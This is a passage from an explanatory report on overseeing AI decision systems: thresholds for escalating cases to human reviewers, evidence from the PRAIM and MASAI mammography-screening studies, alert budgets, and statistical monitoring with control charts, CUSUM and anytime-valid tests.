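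The results for laboratory tests were similar. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and only one was positive, although 11% of the patients screened for the study had the condition. The academics may still have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, and the academics may have given more weight to its long-term risks.

The study also measured reliance. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, so they barely distinguished helpful advice from unhelpful advice. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another language model classified the recommendations, but a satisfaction survey would have missed this problem.

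A process measure is safest as a stand-in for an outcome when a trial has shown that improving the measure also improves the outcome. A correlation between the two is weaker evidence. Visits that end in red contain more errors, but a clinician can sometimes turn a red alert green by adding a sentence to the notes, without changing the patient's treatment. Penda's clinicians wrote longer notes with AI Consult, and the notes alone don't show how much of the extra text reflects better care. Ranking clinicians by their "left in red" rate gives them a reason to write notes that turn alerts green, even if care stays the same.

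Less evidence is needed when the process is very close to the outcome. A claims reviewer who upholds a flag on a file with a real error prevents a wrong payment, so a count of confirmed errors can serve as the outcome. In a clinic, a better diagnosis helps only if it leads to a different treatment that the patient takes and that works.

Some outcome measures are misleading too. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicines they wanted. A clinic that tried to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore prescribe more unnecessary drugs.

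For AI Consult, the "left in red" rate is a good weekly indicator of whether clinicians act on alerts, but it doesn't measure whether patients benefit. Penda could check that more directly by having a second clinician examine a small random sample of patients without seeing the first clinician's notes, then comparing the two treatment plans.

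## Sending a single case to a person: how to set the threshold

Sending a case to a person costs money, and the person may also get it wrong, so escalation is worthwhile only when the model is likely enough to be mistaken. This way of setting the threshold goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which is about pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to declining. The system should decline whenever the expected penalty for answering is greater than the penalty for declining.

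### The cost rule

If a person decides the cases that the model declines, the loss from declining includes that person's mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's error rate.

expected loss if the model decides = *p* × *L*

expected loss if the reviewer decides = *r* + *h* × *L*

Escalation is worthwhile when the first figure is larger than the second. Dividing both by *L* gives the rule:

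escalate when *p* > *r* ÷ *L* + *h*

Suppose a review costs $20, a wrong decision costs $2,000 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. The threshold is then $20/$2,000 + 5% = 6%. If the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, accepting its decision costs $200 on average, while sending the case to a reviewer costs $120 ($20 for the review plus an average of $100 for reviewer errors). If the model has a 3% chance of being wrong, accepting its decision costs $60 on average, and sending the case to a reviewer still costs $120.

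An organisation that assumed its reviewers never made mistakes would leave out *h* and escalate every case above 1%. It would lose money on every case between 1% and 6%, mostly because of its reviewers' mistakes.

The value of *h* should come from escalated cases, which are often harder than ordinary ones. If reviewers get 5% of ordinary cases wrong but 15% of escalated ones, the threshold should be 16%. The same rule applies when a case goes to a stronger model instead of a person, where *r* is that model's price and *h* is its error rate.

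### When the stakes vary

The loss from a wrong decision, *L*, usually varies from case to case. The table keeps the review cost at $20 and the error rate at 5%, and changes only *L*.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $20 | Never escalate |
| $200 | 15% |
| $2,000 | 6% |
| $20,000 | 5.1% |

However high the stakes, the threshold never falls below the reviewer's own error rate, so for high-stakes cases it is more useful to find a better reviewer than to adjust the threshold. Suppose an ordinary reviewer charges $20 and is wrong 5% of the time, while a specialist charges $100 and is wrong 1% of the time. When a mistake costs $2,000, both reviewers cost $120 per case on average, including their mistakes. When a mistake costs $20,000, the specialist costs $300 and the ordinary reviewer $1,020.

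At the claims desk, suppose that reading a file costs $20, wrongly refusing a claim costs $200 and missing a serious error costs $2,000. Reviewers are wrong about 10% of the bad files they see and 10% of the sound ones. For a file with probability *q* of containing a serious error, the desk has three options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay without review | $2,000 × *q* |
| Refuse without review | $200 × (1 − *q*) |
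| Send to a reviewer | $20 + $200 × *q* + $20 × (1 − *q*) |

Review is the cheapest option when *q* is between 2.2% and 42%. The flagged files average 27%, so most of them should probably go to a reviewer. The 930 files just below the flagging threshold average 1.6%, so the desk is right not to review them, except in audits. Above 42%, refusing the claim unread is cheapest. A desk unwilling to do that is in effect assuming that a wrongful refusal costs more than $200. If that cost were $2,000, review would be cheapest between 11% and 89%.

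### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the real chance of error, and a model may be overconfident. Suppose a model gives a set of cases a 4% chance of error, but 10% of them turn out to be wrong. The desk would not review them, and errors would cost an average of $200 per case, compared with $120 for a review. Over 1,000 such cases, the desk would lose $80,000.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the model's probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An organisation can also ignore those probabilities and use audited cases to find the score at which the real error rate reaches 6%. This works as long as higher scores mean higher risk.

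The right threshold can change after a software update. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of a mammography model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, so the top score did not mean the same thing in both versions. The right threshold can also change when a model moves to new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites that did not affect care. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

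### Limited staff and the price of review

Many organisations set the threshold by staff capacity. If reviewers can read 100 cases a day, the 100 riskiest go to them. This choice implies a price for each review, which follows from solving the cost rule for *r* at the cut-off:

implied price of a review = (*p* at the cut-off − *h*) × *L*

Suppose reviewers run out of capacity at cases with a 20% chance of error. With the earlier figures, the implied price of a review is (0.20 − 0.05) × $2,000 = $300. A review costs $20, so the organisation would save about $280 by reviewing one more case at the cut-off, which is a strong argument for hiring more reviewers. If the cut-off were 5.5%, the implied price would be $10, and staff would be reviewing some cases that aren't worth the $20.

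When stakes vary, ranking cases by the chance of error sends the wrong ones to reviewers. Reviewing a $200 case with a 30% chance of error saves only $30 after the cost of the review, while reviewing a $5,000 case with an 8% chance saves $130. The organisation should instead rank cases by (*p* − *h*) × *L*.

Capacity also has to match the period in which people work, because a team with enough reviewers on average can still have too few on a given day. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that balancing a team's workload over a month is different from balancing it every day.

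### Learning to defer

So far *h* has been a single number, but a reviewer may be excellent at some cases and poor at others. Learning to defer means training a system to estimate the model's and the reviewer's chances of error on each case, then sending the case to whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose a claims reviewer gets 2% of handwritten forms and 15% of foreign invoices wrong. If a review costs $20 and $2,000 is at stake, the threshold is 3% for the forms and 16% for the invoices. When the model has an 8% chance of error on a form and on an invoice, only the form should go to the reviewer.

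Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that such a system must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the person does better, a requirement that becomes more demanding as the person's expertise grows. They also note that if delegation required a full account of how everyone on the team behaves, a system with that account could make the decisions itself.

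The difficulty is worst when the reviewer relies on information that the system doesn't have. Suppose the reviewer knows the garage behind half of the repair claims and gets 1% of those wrong, but 15% of the others. The system can't distinguish the two groups, so it uses the reviewer's average error rate of 8%. If the model is wrong on 10% of each group, the system sends every claim to the reviewer, at an average cost of $180 per claim. Sending only the claims from familiar garages would reduce the average to $120. Letting reviewers return a file to the model when they don't know the garage would reduce it to $130.

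Training such a system also takes data on each reviewer's past decisions. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one reviewer's answer per training case, whereas many earlier methods need every reviewer's answer on every case, which few organisations have. It estimates each person's chance of error, then assigns a whole batch of cases within everyone's capacity. In tests on bank-account fraud with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, though real analysts may have less predictable strengths.

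Some methods train the model and the deferral system together, so that the model specialises in the cases it won't pass to a person. Alves and colleagues advise against this because the model will be weakest on the cases it has to take over when staff are absent.

A reviewer's error rate can also rise during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then tire with each case they receive. One starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. If a review costs $20 and $2,000 is at stake, the right threshold for this expert would start at 11%, fall to 1% and then climb towards 31%. A fixed threshold would send too few cases at the peak and too many at the end. After the peak, each escalation also makes the reviewer slightly worse at the next one, which the simple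 rule doesn't account for.

Their system accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled. During training, it adjusts a penalty on escalation until the share of cases going to the expert falls within a set range. With the same share of cases going to people, it was more accurate on four image datasets than methods that ignore fatigue. But the researchers simulated both the experts and their fatigue. Real people, like the airport screeners in Buser's field study, may tire differently.

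### Triggers other than confidence

A model's estimate of its own error is least reliable on cases unlike those in its training data. A claims model trained on car accidents may assign high confidence to a wrong decision about a boat accident. A separate check can measure how much a case differs from the training data and escalate the most unusual ones, regardless of the model's confidence. The simplest trigger of this kind is the model's failure to return a result. In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI system gave no risk score for 0.7% of the examinations assigned to it, and examinations it failed to process went to two radiologists as usual.

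Disagreement between two models is another useful trigger if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong only 0.3% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 4% of cases, they disagree on only 2%, and their agreed answers are wrong 4.1% of the time, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

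A model can also disagree with people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Of the strategies in the study, this one found the most cancers but raised concerns about efficiency, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*.

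When the stakes are very high, organisations may prefer a flat rule, such as having a person review every claim above $100,000. The cost rule would need a trustworthy estimate of a very small *p*, which is hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, auditors would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

Sending an irreversible action to a person is worthwhile even when the person is fairly unreliable. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and there is a 1% chance that the deletion is a mistake that would cost $50,000. A reviewer would stop 70% of mistaken deletions and wrongly block 5% of sound ones, with each wrongly blocked deletion costing $100. Asking the reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.70 × $50,000 = $350 and costs about $25, including the cost of wrongly blocked deletions. Under the simple rule, the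 agent would not have asked, because that rule treats every mistake by the reviewer as a $50,000 loss. If a backup made the deletion easy to undo, the loss might be only $500, and asking would no longer be worthwhile.

A request from the person affected is also a trigger, because that person often has information the model lacks. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 women recalled after AI-supported screening were recalled because they had reported symptoms such as a lump. A claims desk could likewise send a file to a reviewer whenever a customer disputes the model's decision. Some customers will dispute decisions without good reason, but the desk can measure how often these reviews change the outcome.

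### Two thresholds in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found them suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

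The AI system, Vara MG, applied two thresholds, both set in advance on older data. One tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, with a target of 60%. Radiologists still read these, but took a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with no tag. The other threshold picked out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

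The system scored everyone, but radiologists saw the results only if they chose to use its viewer. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 women. The table shows what happened to the safety-net cases among these women.

| Safety net | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Triggered | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

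The "normal" tag was sometimes wrong too. Radiologists sent 8,032 of the examinations tagged normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that leaving all examinations with this tag unread would have cut the reading workload by 57%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower, but the programme would have missed those 20 cancers at that screening.

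PRAIM was an observational study, so the radiologists decided which women were in the AI group. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better zoom. This moved suspicious cases into the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each examination.

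| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8), and recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so both results depend on whether it was right. The researchers tested it in several ways, including a comparison where AI could have had no effect, which showed almost no difference. But an adjustment can't account for factors that nobody recorded. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the system.

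### One reader or two in Sweden

MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, explains why the threshold was set there. Earlier studies had found that 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. The report also cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. Reserving the second reader for the highest-risk examinations should find more cancers per extra reading.

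The system was supposed to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Fewer women therefore had two readers than the researchers had planned. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, adding interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the two reports.

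| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of less favourable subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
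| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers. The trial mainly checked that interval cancers would not rise by 20% or more. The ratio of interval cancer rates with AI to those without was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase that large but did not establish a decrease. The detection rate was higher across age groups and breast densities. It was also higher for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see, the detection rate was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

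The trial tested a whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the threshold. Radiologists also saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make them more alert on high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial also didn't compare different cut-offs, so a score of 9 might have worked better or worse.

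MASAI provides stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI caused the improvement, but 16 radiologists at one Swedish unit did all its readings, on images from one make of mammography machine. PRAIM involved 119 radiologists and five makes of machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, separates trials from observational studies. It advises against using its own average of three prospective studies, including MASAI, because they addressed different questions.

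Neither study can show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of early cancers confined to the milk ducts rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, and some of these might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis either. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend that screening programmes that introduce AI monitor their recall, biopsy and detection rates.

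### Alert fatigue and alert budgets

Alert fatigue means that people respond less carefully to alerts after receiving too many, especially useless ones. Most of the direct evidence is correlational, such as the British nursing study that linked more alerts per shift to more overrides. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) lists alert fatigue among the risks hospitals should monitor, but it is a theoretical paper with no new data on how many alerts are too many.

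By contrast, radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts from PRAIM's safety net, although only 9% of all alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. One possible reason is that the alerts were rare, at roughly one a month for each radiologist who used the viewer. The system also gave no alert if the radiologist had already found the examination suspicious, which avoided many redundant alerts. But the study did not vary the number of alerts, and radiologists might have heeded frequent alerts too, because missing a cancer is so serious.

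Even modest reviewer fatigue can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose the claims desk lowers its threshold so that the model catches 190 of the 200 errors instead of 180. If the scores follow the normal curves behind *d′*, the model will also flag 980 sound files instead of 490, raising the number of files to review from 670 to 1,170. Reviewers currently uphold 90% of the correct flags, or 162 of 180. If the extra work reduced that share to 80%, they would uphold 152 of 190, fewer than before. The change helps only if the share stays above 85%, and even then the desk has to pay for 500 more readings.

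An alert budget limits how many alerts people receive in a given period, and the threshold is set to stay within that limit. PRAIM's 1.5% target worked much like an alert budget. MASAI limited the AI's marks to about 30% of examinations to avoid disturbing the reading or causing more false alarms. If several kinds of alert share a budget, those that most often prevent a serious loss should get the largest share.

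A fixed budget doesn't adjust when the number of bad cases changes. Suppose a storm doubles the claims desk's serious errors to 400 in a week. With the usual threshold, the model would flag about 840 files and miss 40 errors. If the desk kept to its budget of 670 flags, it would have to raise the threshold, and the model would miss about 54. The desk could keep extra reviewers on call and raise the budget whenever the implied price of a review goes well above its real cost.

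## Raising an alarm about the whole system: control charts and sequential tests

Error rates rise and fall by chance even when the system has not changed. Suppose the claims desk slips 50 seeded errors a week into its 10,000 incoming files, so that each one has to get past both the model and the reviewers. Together they normally catch about 40 of the 50 (81%, rounded here to 80%). If they catch only 36 one week, something may be wrong, but the desk would catch 36 or fewer about one week in nine even with no change. An alarm rule sets how bad the figures must get before anyone treats them as a real change.

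### The p-chart

A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits that chance alone will rarely push it past. The version for a proportion is the p-chart:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the normal rate and *n* is the number of cases in each period. The square root is the standard deviation, which is 5.7 percentage points at the desk, so the limits are 63% and 97%. The desk raises an alarm if it catches 31 or fewer of the 50 seeded errors. If nothing has really changed, this happens about once in 400 weeks.

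The chart is slow to detect a moderate fall. If the detection rate drops to 70%, the desk misses about 20 more real errors a week, but it still catches more than 31 seeded errors in most weeks, so the chart raises an alarm in only about one week in seven. With 200 seeded errors a week, the lower limit would be 71.5%, and the same fall would trigger an alarm in about seven weeks out of ten. But the model would flag about 180 of those 200, adding 27% to the 670 files the reviewers usually read.

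### CUSUM: adding up small shortfalls

The p-chart ignores everything before the current week. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm together. The desk updates it with one line of arithmetic:

new CUSUM = the larger of 0 and (old CUSUM + errors missed this week − *k*)

The desk raises an alarm when the CUSUM exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the number of misses in a normal week and the number in a bad one, so the sum tends to fall back to zero in normal times and climb after a decline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for counts:

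*k* = (bad − normal) ÷ ln(bad ÷ normal)

The desk normally misses 10 of 50 and would miss 15 if its detection rate fell to 70%. So *k* is 5 ÷ ln(1.5) = 12.3, which the chapter's method rounds to 12. Setting *h* at 9 gives about one false alarm in 400 weeks, the same as the p-chart. In this invented run, the detection rate falls to 70% at the start of week 4.

| Week | Seeded errors missed | Detection rate | Misses minus 12 | CUSUM |
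|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 82% | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 80% | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 70% | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 72% | +2 | 5 |
| 6 | 16 | 68% | +4 | 9 |
| 7 | 15 | 70% | +3 | 12 (alarm) |

The p-chart would have given no alarm, because no week fell below 63%. The CUSUM also helps date the change, which probably began soon after the sum was last at zero, in week 3. Dividing the sum by the number of weeks it has been above zero and adding *k* estimates the new level at 12 + 12 ÷ 4 = 15 misses a week, or a detection rate of 70%.

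An analyst can update a CUSUM after every case instead of at the end of each week. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes a version updated after every operation. At the desk, each missed error would add ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41 and each caught one would subtract 0.13. If some cases are harder than others, the analyst can replace the 20% with the expected chance of a miss for each case, so that a run of hard files isn't mistaken for a decline in performance.

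### Average run length

The average run length is the average number of periods before a chart gives an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a real decline. The table compares the two charts, counting only alarms for a decline.

| Detection rate | Average weeks to alarm, p-chart | Average weeks to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | about 400 | about 400 |
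| 75% | 35 | 12 |
| 70% | 7 | 4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A CUSUM detects small declines much faster than a three-sigma chart (one with limits three standard deviations from normal), but is slightly slower for large ones. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that people often run both for this reason. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent weeks the most weight, is a compromise between the two. Dolin and colleagues recommend all three kinds of chart for AI in healthcare. In a simulation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a clinic received 100 X-rays a day and the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%. A three-sigma chart was poor at detecting the change in the daily average, while a CUSUM detected it on the first day.

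Setting control limits at three standard deviations is a convention, and those limits may be far too wide for the desk. A missed error costs $2,000, so a fall to 70% costs about $40,000 a week. With limits at two standard deviations, the p-chart would detect the fall in 2.3 weeks on average instead of 7.1, saving about $190,000. False alarms would occur about once every 32 weeks. If each one took $5,000 of staff time to investigate, the extra cost would be about $7,400 a year, so the tighter limits would pay for themselves if such a fall happened even once in 25 years. This leaves out the risk that staff stop taking alarms seriously.

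The run lengths also assume that the desk knows its normal detection rate. After ten weeks and 500 seeded errors, it would know the rate only to within about 3.5 percentage points. If the true rate were 78% rather than 80%, the p-chart would give a false alarm about every 130 weeks instead of every 400. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore recommends wider limits when the baseline is an estimate. The p-chart formula also assumes that normal weeks differ only by chance. If the mix of files normally varies too, the desk should base its limits on the observed spread in weekly detection rates.

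### Why repeated significance tests mislead

If a manager skips the charts and instead tests each week whether the detection rate since launch differs significantly from 80%, the risk of a false alarm grows with every test. When the true rate is still 80%, a single ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five weekly tests, 25% after twenty and 32% after fifty, and it approaches certainty if the testing continues indefinitely.

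Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem and are easiest to understand as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets, on every seeded error, that the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. The bettor's money is multiplied by 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5 when the desk misses the error and by 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875 when the desk catches it. If the true rate is still 80%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the bet is fair.

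By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If the desk raises an alarm at $20, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%, however often it looks and whenever it decides to stop. More generally, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the alarm threshold is 1 ÷ α for a false alarm probability of at most α. That paper describes using the method within single tasks, where a monitor scores a language model's work after every step and must flag few of the runs that would have succeeded.

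If the detection rate is 70% from the outset, the bettor reaches $20 after about 115 seeded errors, or a little over two weeks. If the decline comes after ten normal weeks, the bettor typically has less than a thousandth of a cent left by then and would need about eleven weeks at 70% to reach $20. A CUSUM is in effect the same bet on a logarithmic scale, except that the bettor's money is topped up to $1 whenever it drops below that. The top-ups keep it ready for a late decline, but they also make an eventual false alarm certain. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) therefore describes the average run length without a change as a monitor's "lifespan" before someone has to reset it. The plain bet is suited to a trial period for a new model, while a CUSUM is better for monitoring with no end date.

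Anytime-valid methods can also ignore harmless changes. The tests in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) check for a significant increase in a chosen measure of error, so a change in the inputs that does little damage shouldn't set them off. Zhang and colleagues' method combines a few true labels with many machine labels. When they ran it repeatedly on a question-answering model with no real change, the false alarm rate stayed below their 15% target at every point in time.

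### The cost of watching many indicators

Each indicator adds false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations on both sides, an indicator that follows a normal curve gives a false alarm in 0.27% of weeks. Twenty independent indicators give at least one in 1 − 0.9973²⁰ = 5.3% of weeks, or about every 19 weeks. With limits at two standard deviations, they would give at least one false alarm in about 60% of weeks.

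Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray systems on past images at British hospitals. They ran a separate CUSUM chart for each finding, system and direction of change, and set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. Four charts signalled, one of them for an apparent rise in reports of a mass in the chest. At that rate, about eighty charts would produce four false alarms on average. The researchers did not adjust for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of the signals may be false.

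The desk could widen the limits to about 3.8 standard deviations on each indicator, so that all twenty together would have the same false alarm rate as one indicator at the original limits. But this would lower the limit for the detection rate from 63% to 58%, and a fall in that rate to 70% would then trigger an alarm about once in 21 weeks instead of once in seven. It makes more sense to let two or three indicators raise alarms and use the rest to work out the cause.

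The desk has to choose those few in advance. If it waits to see which indicator moved most and then tests that one, the calculated false alarm rate no longer applies. The choice also matters because, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, a measure poorly matched to the change that occurs may have little or no power to detect it. For example, a CUSUM of detected errors will not react to a rise in false refusals. If the desk sets its escalation threshold from the model's probabilities, it could also use the chart proposed in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which signals when those probabilities stop matching the outcomes.

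### Upper and lower limits for the override rate

The override rate can signal trouble by rising or falling, whereas a detection rate is a concern only when it falls. The desk's normal override rate of 69% on 670 flags puts the control limits at 63% and 74%. A worse model that pushed the rate up to 76% would cross the upper limit, and reviewers who brought it down to 51% by upholding a quarter of the flags unread would cross the lower one. A manager who assumed that overrides mean a bad model, and so set only an upper limit, would get no alarm about the unread flags.

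Luis and colleagues also tracked how often readers agreed with the AI. At each of two sites, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement was stable at one site. At the other, the researchers' statistical model implies a rise from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. The rise was statistically significant across the group, but no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limits. The researchers say they can't tell whether the rise reflected justified trust or automation bias, because the study had no correct answers to compare against.

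### Control charts at two hospitals

At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, an AI system outlines organs on scans for radiotherapy, and staff correct the outlines before a doctor approves them. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a control chart of how much staff changed the outlines, which needs no ground truth beyond the approved version. The software saved each outline before and after editing and compared the two on four geometric measures. It flagged a single outline if at least three of the measures fell outside limits of roughly two standard deviations. It also flagged a shift if nine results in a row fell on the same side of the normal value, and a drift if six in a row rose or fell.

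Over six months and 3,093 outlines, the charts flagged 93 single outlines, 16 shifts and one drift. Staff had made unusually large edits to 88 of the 93 and unusually small ones to the other five. Investigators traced 12 to human error. Four of the shifts concerned the humerus, the upper arm bone, and came after a software upgrade. The average for that bone moved outside the limits and staff noticed the same decline in their daily work, so the alarm was almost certainly real.

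The other 12 shifts were temporary and stayed within the limits. Some were probably chance, because nine results in a row will land on one side of the median about once every 511 results even when nothing has changed. The hospital ignored very small differences, which makes such runs rarer. The researchers did not test how many real declines the charts would miss. They found that staff tended to edit less in ordinary use than during initial testing. This could be a sign of automation bias, but the hospital had told staff not to spend long on edits that made no clinical difference.

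The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, which together process over 10,000 sets of images a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that some of the most useful alarms came from the crudest indicator, the number of times each algorithm ran. This count dropped to zero for two algorithms. In one case, somebody had changed the label on a type of brain scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had cut off a prostate algorithm, which the clinic then retired because a replacement was already in use. Accuracy measures would have missed both faults because an algorithm that doesn't run produces no errors to count.

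Another chart showed far more reviews than expected for an algorithm that measures body composition. One new user had been reviewing its results by mistake while looking for those of a kidney-stone algorithm, and the team improved its training materials.

Some faults become clear only when someone reviews many failures together. An algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck kept failing, so specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked different when staff reported it. The annual review traced the failures to unusually large images and thin slices, mostly from a new kind of CT scanner. The clinic stopped sending those images to the algorithm while it built a new one.

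### Finding the cause

An alarm for a fall in the pair's detection rate doesn't show whether the model or the reviewers changed. The desk can use seeded errors to find out which, if it records whether the model flagged each one and whether a reviewer upheld the flag. In the invented run, the desk missed 60 of 200 seeded errors from week 4 to week 7. Suppose the model failed to flag 20 of them and the reviewers dismissed 40 of the 180 it did flag. The model is performing as usual, but the reviewers would normally have dismissed only 18. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the investigation should start with the reviewers.

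The desk also needs to look at the incoming cases. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a similar approach that tracks changes in the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them. The table lists some common patterns.

| Seeded errors flagged by the model | Flagged seeded errors upheld | Other evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | As usual | Case mix unchanged | A change in the model, its threshold or its data feed |
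| As usual | Fewer | More flags per reviewer | Overloaded reviewers |
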